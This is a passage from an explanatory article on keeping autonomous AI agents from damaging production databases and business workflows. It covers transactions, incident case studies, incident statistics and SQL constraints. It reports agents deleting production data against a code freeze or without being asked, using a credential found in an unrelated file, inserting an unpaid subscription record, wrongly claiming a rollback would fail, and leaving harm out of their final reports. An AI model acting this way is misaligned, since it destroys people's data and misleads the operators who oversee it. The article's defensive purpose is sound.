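# Keeping autonomous AI agents from corrupting production databases and business workflows

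## What an agent can break in a database or a business process

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies now connect agents to the databases that hold their customer, order and payment records, and to the services that take payments and send mail. Engineers call the live version of such a system "production" and the test copy "staging". An agent with access to production can handle a refund request overnight, but it can also empty the orders table or pay the same customer twice.

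Database engineers have dealt with faulty programs and careless operators for about half a century, and many of the defences against faulty agents come from that work. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) counted about one system failure a year from operator error and several from errors in application programs, and concluded that these errors had become the main limit on reliability, ahead of the manufacturer's hardware and software. An agent both writes the statements, as a programmer would, and runs them against the live system, as an operator would.

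### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. A tool might run a database query, send a request to a web service or execute a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system).

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the tool-use loop. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the operation and sends the result back with the whole conversation so far. The model then either makes another tool call or stops, usually with a final answer. The model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code, usually the developer's, executes each call, so there is always a place to check the call before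 it runs.

Anthropic notes that the model receives a tool's description and its result, but never the code behind it. If a tool named `cancel_order` also emails the customer and the description leaves this out, the model can't take the email into account.

The closing message is also a poor record of what happened. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) points out that an agent's output also includes the changes made by its tool calls, and a single turn can contain hundreds of those calls. Bolin is writing about files on a programmer's machine. In a shop's database, the changes remain after the conversation ends, and a message such as "I have refunded the customer" may not match the tables.

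### A refund agent in an online shop

One example will serve from here on. An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer who has paid $120 for an order asks for money back. The shop's database has a row for the order, with the amount paid and a status, and a second table that lists refunds. The money itself moves at a payment provider, an outside company, and another outside service sends the email. The shop has three rules:

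- Refunds on an order may never add up to more than the payment, here $120.
- The status may move only from paid to approved, and from approved to refunded.
- The confirmation email goes out after the refund.

The first rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold in the data at all times, so anyone can test it by looking at the tables at a single moment. The second concerns the order's workflow state, the record of how far a business case has progressed. A single look can't test this rule, because a row that reads "refunded" doesn't show whether it ever read "approved". Gray's definition of a system's consistency constraints covers both kinds of rule, since it includes assertions about the values of records and about the allowed transformations of those values. The email rule is even harder to test, because half of it concerns a customer's inbox, which is outside the database.

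In a successful refund, the agent reads the order, sets it to approved, asks the provider to return the money, records the refund, sets the order to refunded and sends the email. This takes about six tool calls, and the process can stop or go wrong between any two of them.

### Three routes to the data

An agent can act on a database most directly by sending it statements in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing tables. This gives the agent the most freedom, and only its permissions and the rules the database enforces can block a bad statement.

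The agent can also work through an application's interface (an API, a fixed set of operations that a program offers to other programs). For example, it can request a refund through the shop's own software, which can check the amount and the status of the order before changing a table. This limits what the agent can do and is usually safer, but it is only as safe as the software's checks. The payment provider and the email service also have APIs, and their operations have effects outside the shop's systems.

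The third route, infrastructure commands, is easy to forget. Cloud companies distinguish the data plane from the control plane. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets their routes. For a database, the data plane is the statements that act on the data inside it, while the control plane is the commands that create, change or destroy the database as a whole.

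A safeguard on the control plane may not protect the data plane, and vice versa. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* describes a lock that prevents users from deleting a database but not from deleting all the data in it through queries. Conversely, a company can restrict its agent to reading two tables and still lose the whole database if the agent finds a cloud credential that can delete the server.

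A single command can delete a managed database and, by default, its automated backups, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Nobody can cancel the deletion once it has begun. Manual snapshots survive, and the command also takes a final snapshot unless the caller sets an option to skip it, as the documentation's sample request does. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* adds that the command fails while deletion protection is on, and that the support team may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days.

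An agent with a shell may have all three routes, whether or not anyone intended it. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) work through an invented example in *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of agents. A developer who runs a small booking platform has an assistant that answers customer email and runs shell commands. The assistant queries the production database from that shell, and its working folder contains a file with the database password and the keys to outside services.

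### What a transaction guarantees

A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. To record the refund, the agent or the shop's software would send something like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (1042, 120);
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 1042;
COMMIT;
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction and `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent. Before the commit, `ROLLBACK` discards them. If the server loses power between the two middle lines, the database also discards the refund row, so the shop never has a refund on record for an order still marked "approved".

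*Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) named the four properties behind this and coined the acronym ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that a transaction that commits leaves the data within the rules. Isolation hides a transaction's unfinished changes from others running at the same time, so a report on the day's refunds cannot include a half-finished update. Durability means that once the database has confirmed a commit, the change survives any later crash.

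Two of these properties, consistency and isolation, guarantee less in practice than their names suggest. Haerder and Reuter treat every successful transaction as correct by definition, but a real database can check only declared rules, and nobody may have declared that a refund can't exceed the payment. Isolation has several levels, and the weaker ones allow write skew, in which two simultaneous transactions each pass a check alone but together break the rule it was meant to enforce.

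Agents also tend to commit each change before they can check it. *Transactions*, in the PostgreSQL manual, explains that a statement without a `BEGIN` before it runs in its own transaction, which commits immediately if the statement succeeds. (Some client libraries add `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` themselves, so a developer has to check what a given tool does.) An agent that sends one statement per tool call without `BEGIN` therefore commits at every step, and can no longer roll the change back by the time the model receives the result and might notice a mistake.

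### Why transactions do not settle the matter

If the agent tries to delete one test entry from the refunds table but omits the `WHERE` clause, which selects the row, the database deletes every row. PostgreSQL's *DELETE* calls the result "a valid, but empty table". The deletion satisfies all four ACID properties because it happened in full, broke no declared rule, was never visible to other programs half done, and will survive a power cut. The database cannot distinguish it from a deletion that somebody wanted.

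Once a transaction with faulty data has committed, Haerder and Reuter write, only "countertransactions" can remove its effects. This is now usually called compensation, which means taking a new action to offset an earlier one. Gray gives the example of correcting an underpayment with a further transaction that pays the difference. He compares this with the old bookkeeping rule that an accountant never alters an entry but adds a correcting one. But compensation requires information, and the refunds can be restored only if someone still has a copy of what the rows contained.

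Actions outside the database are harder to undo. Gray separates protected actions, which the system can undo, from real ones, which it cannot, such as those of cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. In the shop, a change to the orders table is protected, but the email is real. The refund at the payment provider is also real, at least relative to the shop's database, since a `ROLLBACK` there has no effect on another company's books. If the agent sends the email between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` and the commit then fails, the customer holds a confirmation of a refund that the shop has no record of. The shop can compensate with a second email, but the customer has already read the first one. Taking back money that has reached a customer's card is harder still, and may need the customer's consent.

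An agent cannot always wrap a whole job, outside calls included, in one long transaction. Haerder and Reuter had transactions of 10 milliseconds to a second in mind, and they already conceded that design work lasting days or weeks could not feasibly be one indivisible action. A refund that waits overnight for a manager's approval has the same problem. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adds that agents decide their steps as they go and call outside tools that may not support transactions, so a failure can leave partial updates or duplicated outside actions. *Cordon* (2026), a proposed system for running agents' tool calls, also addresses this problem, which it attributes to the lack of a transaction boundary between a model's tool use and its lasting effects.

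### Four kinds of harm

The damage an agent can do falls into four kinds, and they call for different defences.

The most obvious kind of damage is destruction, in which the agent deletes rows, tables or the whole database with a database statement or an infrastructure command. Someone usually notices quickly because pages stop loading. Partial destruction can be harder to notice. If the agent empties the refunds table, an order that the shop has already refunded appears unrefunded, and a check that adds up past refunds will allow another $120.

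Silently wrong values are harder to find because nothing fails. In the booking example by Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a well-formed statement that includes the age condition but omits the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers then receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund them, and the revenue report is wrong, even though no attacker was involved. Invariants still allow many wrong values. If the shop's customer returns one item worth $40 and the agent refunds the full $120, the refund satisfies the invariant because it is not more than $120, but the shop loses $80.

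Wrong values also spread as other programs read and act on them. Gray describes an early proposal to record which transactions had depended on which data, so that a correction could reach every affected transaction. Most people who looked at it were put off by the bookkeeping and the likely slowness, and a later analysis showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. The damage from a wrong value therefore depends a good deal on how long it remains uncorrected.

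An illegal workflow state is one that a business case should never have reached, or should not have reached by the path it took, such as an order that was shipped but never paid for. Each field may look fine by itself. If the refund agent changes an order from paid to refunded without the required approval, a rule that checks only whether the new status is a permitted value will accept the change. Direct SQL makes this kind of error easy because in many systems only the application's code enforces the order of steps, and a direct statement bypasses that code. Workflow states can also trigger other actions. For example, a warehouse that packs every order marked "paid" will pack one that the agent marked by mistake.

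Interruptions can leave a process half-finished or duplicated. Suppose the agent asks the provider to return $40 for the one item, and the provider does so, but the connection drops before the answer arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never got through. If it gives up, the customer has the money but the order is still marked "approved". If it tries again, the customer gets $80, and the $120 limit doesn't catch this error either.

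The standard remedy for the second case is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. With the payment company Stripe, for example, the caller generates a unique key and sends it with the request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service saves the status code and body of its first response under that key and returns them for any later request with the same key, even if the response was a server error. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the case where the operation succeeds but the response never reaches the caller. The retry then returns the stored result without a second charge. This works only if the retry carries the same key. If the tool leaves the model to fill in the key, and the model writes a new one for each attempt, the provider treats the retry as a new request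 and makes the payment again.

A key does not help when a process stops midway and does not resume. A person or program has to find the order still marked "approved" and either carry out the remaining steps or compensate for those already taken. The saga pattern is designed for this. It splits a long process into separately committed steps and pairs each with a compensating action.

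## How agents have deleted or damaged production data

Nearly all the well-documented cases of agents damaging production data are deletions. They involve coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer, and no attacker took part. The people who lost data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS published detailed accounts, but the Amazon case relies on anonymous sources whom the company contradicts, and the account of the July 2026 loss is a news site's retelling of a Reddit post.

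### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change production. Fortune, citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent ran unauthorised commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

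The freeze was an instruction and didn't remove the agent's access. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

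In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline to test its reported cause, which was that development work and the live site shared a database. They asked agents to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests used the production database and recreated the table of executives during setup, so an agent that ran the tests to check its fix wiped 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. No records disappeared in 15 control sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

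This shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss during a freeze, but Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs, so they couldn't confirm that Lemkin's agent was running tests. They also tried two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in three sessions each. Both asked for permission and deleted nothing.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

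A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had failed in December, but Amazon publicly rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for analysing spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

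The Decoder reports that Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so both sides accept that they were. The two sides disagree about whether the agent's decision or the engineer's broad permissions caused the incident. Neither reports any lost data, so this is a case of an agent destroying infrastructure and interrupting a service.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev lost the database for DataTalks.Club's courses, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) recounts the night of 26 February almost hour by hour.

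Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Without the file, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet. `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the file lists.

Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. The state file was still on an old computer, so when the agent ran Terraform at about 10 p.m., Terraform began to build a second copy of the existing infrastructure. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

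While the agent worked through the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the job this way and would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

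That reasoning would have been sound an hour earlier, when the state file covered only the new resources, but an old file that listed the production system had since replaced it. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and let the command run. By about 11 p.m., it had deleted the course platform's database, network and servers.

The automated snapshots disappeared too, as they do by default when someone deletes a managed database on AWS. Grigorev could see in the event log that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

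Several ordinary safeguards were missing. Nobody reviewed what the destroy command would delete, deletion protection was off, and the only backups were AWS's automated ones. Grigorev had also never fully tested a restore, and he now tests one every night.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with one request.

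The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across credentials that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string that authenticates a program's requests, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

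*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, describes the same sequence of events. The token had Railway's widest scope, which gave it access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which users could cancel them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

The accounts differ on the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation to support this. Abdelwahab writes that the older API route the agent called also made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

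More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, car-rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane helped the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

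The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Crane's account and in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's incident monitor files *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* under 27 April, which is when Crane announced the recovery.

### Claude Opus 5 and a shadow database, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the schema (the definition of the tables).

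The project used Prisma, a tool that changes a schema through a series of scripts called migrations. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing schemas. For some comparisons Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by running the migrations again. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma emptied the production database.

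The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were not recreated because the project's outdated migrations didn't include them, and the other 20 came back empty. The agent soon stopped, reported that it had destroyed the database and said it was at fault. Part of the content was recovered from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

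One of the command's arguments made it dangerous, but someone approving commands by name might well have allowed it because a "diff" is normally harmless. A separate test database, or an account with read-only access to production, would have prevented the loss even if nobody noticed the mistake.

### Later reports

Reports continued through the autumn of 2026, but they add little about databases. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is about a developer's files that Claude Code allegedly deleted. Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that an agent had wiped a finished season from a production server. Wang and colleagues checked a report that an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, and found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

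### Wrong records and wrong payments

Public accounts of agents issuing duplicate refunds, skipping approvals or putting orders in the wrong status are hard to find. None matches the detail of Grigorev's or Crane's account, though a few are nearly as detailed.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to create a demo account with realistic data. The app's free tier limited what the account could do, so the agent used stored credentials to insert a paid subscription record directly into the production database, though nobody had asked it to upgrade the account. This created a paid subscription without a payment, a state the workflow should not allow. The paper also describes an agent that managed a cryptocurrency treasury and sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency.

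PocketOS's recovery caused a similar problem. After Crane restored the old backup, newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Restoring an old backup can leave a database inconsistent with every outside service that kept running.

This kind of damage gets less attention partly because nothing stops working. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30. A wrong refund can also go unnoticed until someone compares the shop's records with the payment provider's.

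The agent may not notice either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that agents themselves corrected about a fifth of their operational errors, such as wrong paths and malformed commands. Feedback from the shell or a tool often exposes these errors immediately, but a refund for the wrong amount returns the same success message as a correct one. The agent's report is also a poor substitute for a check. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

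Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for replication, 67 involved coding agents, 10 involved payments or trading and 5 involved agents that deal with customers. Developers post about their tools in public, but finance departments usually don't, and companies have little reason to publish an accounting error they have already corrected. The small number of reported business errors is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

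### What the incident counts include

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents in the same report, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They were looking for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share, so the figure is not a count of agents destroying data.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and contained a screenshot or a shared chat. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as openly disregarding the user's wishes. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698. The threshold is fairly low, since a post could score 5 with partial evidence, minor behaviour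 or some doubt about its credibility. Of the 698 posts, 516 scored exactly 5.

This collection includes the deletion at DataTalks.Club, but also a case in which an agent published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that misunderstood instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the database deletions better than scheming.

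Other lists count different things:

- *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. The number is close to 698 by coincidence.
- Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 170 involved data loss.
- Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 487 events, many of them demonstrations by security researchers. Only 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm.
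- *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against the user's intention, 18 of them from METR's own tests.
- The security company Cyera advertises 188 cases of damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. It also sells products against such damage.

Wang and colleagues give the most informative breakdown of data loss in real use. They found 72 incidents that caused harm outside research and testing, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

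None of these lists gives a failure rate, because they contain an unknown and unrepresentative share of the failures and nobody publishes how many times agents ran with access to something they could damage. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate one. Real harm occurred in 24% of its records of generative AI systems that took an action themselves, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. The figure therefore depends on who publishes and can't measure the risk of using an agent.

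Growth in the counts is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues list 13 suitable incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. If agent use grew more than sevenfold and people reported failures at the same rate, agents became safer per run. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a 4.9-fold rise between their first and last months, which they too say wider use and changes in reporting might explain.

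Individual entries also contain errors. The OECD's AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually changing a number, a date or a model name.

### Who is to blame

Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent plan, apply and destroy infrastructure without his review, and for relying on backups he hadn't tested. In its statement on Kiro, Amazon also holds the operator responsible, meaning whoever connects the agent to the system. The best argument for this view is that the operator decides what the agent can reach. In most of these cases, narrower access would have prevented the loss, whatever the model did.

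Crane's best argument against Railway is that operators can't guard against a danger they weren't told about. Railway didn't warn on its website that a token for managing domains could delete a production volume, and its API required no confirmation. Abdelwahab replies that the request was authenticated and that customers' scripts rely on the API to carry out such requests. Railway also offered narrower tokens, contrary to Crane's claim that every token had full access. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make this choice clear and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. Crane has the better case on this point, and Railway's change to its API supports it.

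The case for blaming the model is strongest in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. Both agents acted against their instructions, and the PocketOS agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it. A careful employee would have stopped to ask. In defence of the model's maker, Nolan (2026) points out in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Claude Code lets users require approval before it acts. Claude had also advised Grigorev against the shared setup. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had publicly addressed its part in the PocketOS deletion when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

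Crane also relies on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked why it had deleted the data, and a fluent explanation may not match the process that led to the deletion. Wang and colleagues instead disregarded agents' explanations and changed one element of the situation at a time.

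Their experiments cover 108 replications and five current models. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions that contained the reported hazard, and in at most 1% of the sessions without it. The higher rates aren't failure rates for ordinary use either, because the experimenters put the hazard in those sessions. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained only 2%.

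These figures support the view that the setup is to blame, but they don't rule out the models as a cause. If all five share a weakness, the differences between them will be small however serious it is. The 2% does show that replacing one of these models with another would have helped little. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better, with harm in 12% of sessions on a subset where the other five ranged from 15% to 35%.

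Wang and colleagues also tested warnings on replications that a model had usually failed, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message reduced this only to 67% to 80%. A note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, worked much better. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and none of the other four models did so in more than 62%. So the agents often didn't recognise the danger in what they were about to do. But in 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model recognised the hazard and went ahead anyway.

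Wang and colleagues could not reproduce their cloud versions of the Terraform and Kiro deletions with any model, probably because the published reports omit most of what the agent had seen beforehand. Experiments therefore support blaming the setup in the Replit case, but in the DataTalks.Club and Amazon cases that explanation relies on the accounts of the people involved.

Responsibility can be shared, and a model that ignores instructions is at fault even if its operator was careless. But the operator and the provider can prevent the next loss more reliably than the model can, because they can take away the permission or delay the deletion. The table compares the five cases on these points.

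| Case | Trigger | Permission | Missing check | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Development work during a code freeze | Write access to production from development | Separate databases and an enforced freeze | Lemkin recovered the data manually |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Changes that engineers let Kiro make | A misconfigured role with broad permissions | Peer review of production access | No reported data loss; interruption of 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
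| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Removal of duplicate resources with an old state file | Control of the whole AWS setup through Terraform | Review of the planned deletions, and deletion protection | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Mismatched credentials in staging | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | Confirmation or delay for deletions through the API | A three-month-old backup, then recovery by Railway |
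| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Schema comparison with production as the shadow database | Direct access to production and freedom to run commands | A separate test database, and approval of risky commands | Partial, from backups and other sources |

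## Writing down what must stay true and having the database enforce it

A database rejects a change only if the change breaks a declared rule, and the online shop has not yet declared any of its three rules. Once a rule is declared in the database, it applies to every statement, whichever program or person sends it. If the engineers put the rules only in the agent's instructions, the agent could ignore them, as the Replit agent ignored its own instructions.

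### Finding the rules

Few companies keep a list of their invariants. Some rules are checks in application code, some are in the reports that accountants use to reconcile payments, and some are only in the memory of whoever last repaired the data. One way to test a candidate rule is to write a query that lists its violations. For the refund limit, this would be:

```sql
SELECT o.id FROM orders o JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
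GROUP BY o.id, o.amount_paid
HAVING sum(r.amount) > o.amount_paid;
```

The result should be empty. If it isn't, either the rule is wrong (perhaps the shop sometimes adds a goodwill payment) or the data is already damaged, and someone has to find out which before turning the rule on.

Application code is usually the best place to look for undeclared rules. *Protecting Data Integrity of Web Applications with Database Constraints* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes CFinder, a program that searches code for patterns that imply a rule. For example, if the code looks up an email address and creates an account only when it finds no match, the developers evidently assume that addresses are unique. In eight web applications, CFinder found 210 rules that the databases didn't declare. About 78% of these findings were correct, so a person still has to check each one.

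Language models can also suggest rules, but less reliably. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) tested four models on reorganising tables to remove redundancy. This depends on functional dependencies, where the value of one column determines the value of another. The models averaged 0.341 on the simplest tasks, but 0.205 when they had to work out the dependencies from sample data and written business rules. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) found that models often infer plausible relationships from column names, and recommended checking these against the application's requirements. A model can draft the list of rules, but someone who knows the business should approve it.

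### What each kind of constraint can express

Several of the shop's rules fit in the definition of the refunds table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  id         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id   integer NOT NULL REFERENCES orders ON DELETE RESTRICT,
  amount     numeric NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
  request_id text    NOT NULL UNIQUE
);
```

The primary key gives each refund its own identifier. `REFERENCES` declares a foreign key, so every refund must belong to an order that exists. The `CHECK` constraint rejects zero and negative amounts. `UNIQUE` prevents the shop from recording the same request twice, as long as a retry carries the same `request_id`.

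The foreign key can also block deletions. With `ON DELETE RESTRICT`, an agent that runs `DELETE FROM orders` without a `WHERE` clause gets an error if any order has a refund, and the database keeps every order. With `ON DELETE CASCADE`, the same statement would also delete the refunds. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* recommends cascading only when the dependent rows are components of the deleted one, as order lines are of an order. The foreign key doesn't protect the refunds themselves, so `DELETE FROM refunds` still succeeds.

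Constraints often let missing values through. A `CHECK` passes when its expression evaluates to null, and the database normally skips a foreign key check when any of the key's columns is null. An agent that leaves a field empty can therefore get past both, unless the column is also `NOT NULL`.

A `CHECK` also can't read any row except the one being changed, so it can't add up an order's refunds. Developers sometimes work around this limit by calling a function that reads other rows. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this may appear to work in simple tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold, and it can cause a backup restore to fail.

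Two other declarations do compare rows. A partial unique index enforces uniqueness among only some rows, so it can allow one open refund request per order and any number of closed ones. An exclusion constraint rejects any pair of rows that conflict under a chosen comparison. A car-rental company could use one to prevent overlapping reservations of the same car.

Rules that fit none of these need code inside the database. A trigger is a routine that runs whenever a row changes, and it can read other tables and raise an error. A stored procedure is a routine that a program calls by name. The shop can remove the agent's permission to write to the tables and let it call only `issue_refund(order, amount)`, which runs all the checks and then makes all the changes. The agent chooses two values and writes no SQL. This suits an agent with a narrow job, but every new kind of change needs a new procedure.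 The constraints are still worth having, because other programs write to the same tables.

### Legal status transitions

A `CHECK` can't enforce the shop's rule about status changes, because it sees the new status and not the old one. A trigger sees both. The shop can keep the legal moves in a small table, `allowed_moves`, with one row for each pair, and have the trigger look up every change:

```sql
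CREATE FUNCTION check_move() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM allowed_moves
                 WHERE from_status = OLD.status
                   AND to_status   = NEW.status) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'order % cannot go from % to %',
                    OLD.id, OLD.status, NEW.status;
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END $$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER order_moves BEFORE UPDATE ON orders
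FOR EACH ROW WHEN (OLD.status IS DISTINCT FROM NEW.status)
EXECUTE FUNCTION check_move();
```

An agent that tries to change order 1042 from paid to refunded now gets an error identifying the illegal change. But the trigger runs only on updates, so the agent could still insert a new order already marked "refunded". A second trigger should require every new order to start as paid.

There is a bigger gap. The agent can set the order to approved and then to refunded, and both moves are legal. The order of the steps is right, but nobody has approved anything. The approval therefore has to be a record that the agent can't create. Suppose managers enter approvals in a table of their own, each with an order and an amount, and the agent's account can read that table but not write to it. Each refund then carries an `approval_id`, which can't be null, and two more constraints tie it to the approval:

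```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds
  ADD UNIQUE (approval_id),
  ADD FOREIGN KEY (approval_id, order_id, amount)
      REFERENCES approvals (id, order_id, amount);
```

The three columns in `approvals` need a unique constraint of their own, because a foreign key can only point to columns that have one. A refund now has to match an approval in both order and amount, and each approval can be used only once. The status trigger should also check for an approval before it lets an order's status change to approved.

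This holds only if the agent's account can't alter the tables or drop the triggers. The constraints also don't cover the payment provider, so the refund tool should record the refund first and call the provider only if the database accepts it. Rules like this one, about the order of tool calls, need a check outside the database.

### Why many rules are in application code

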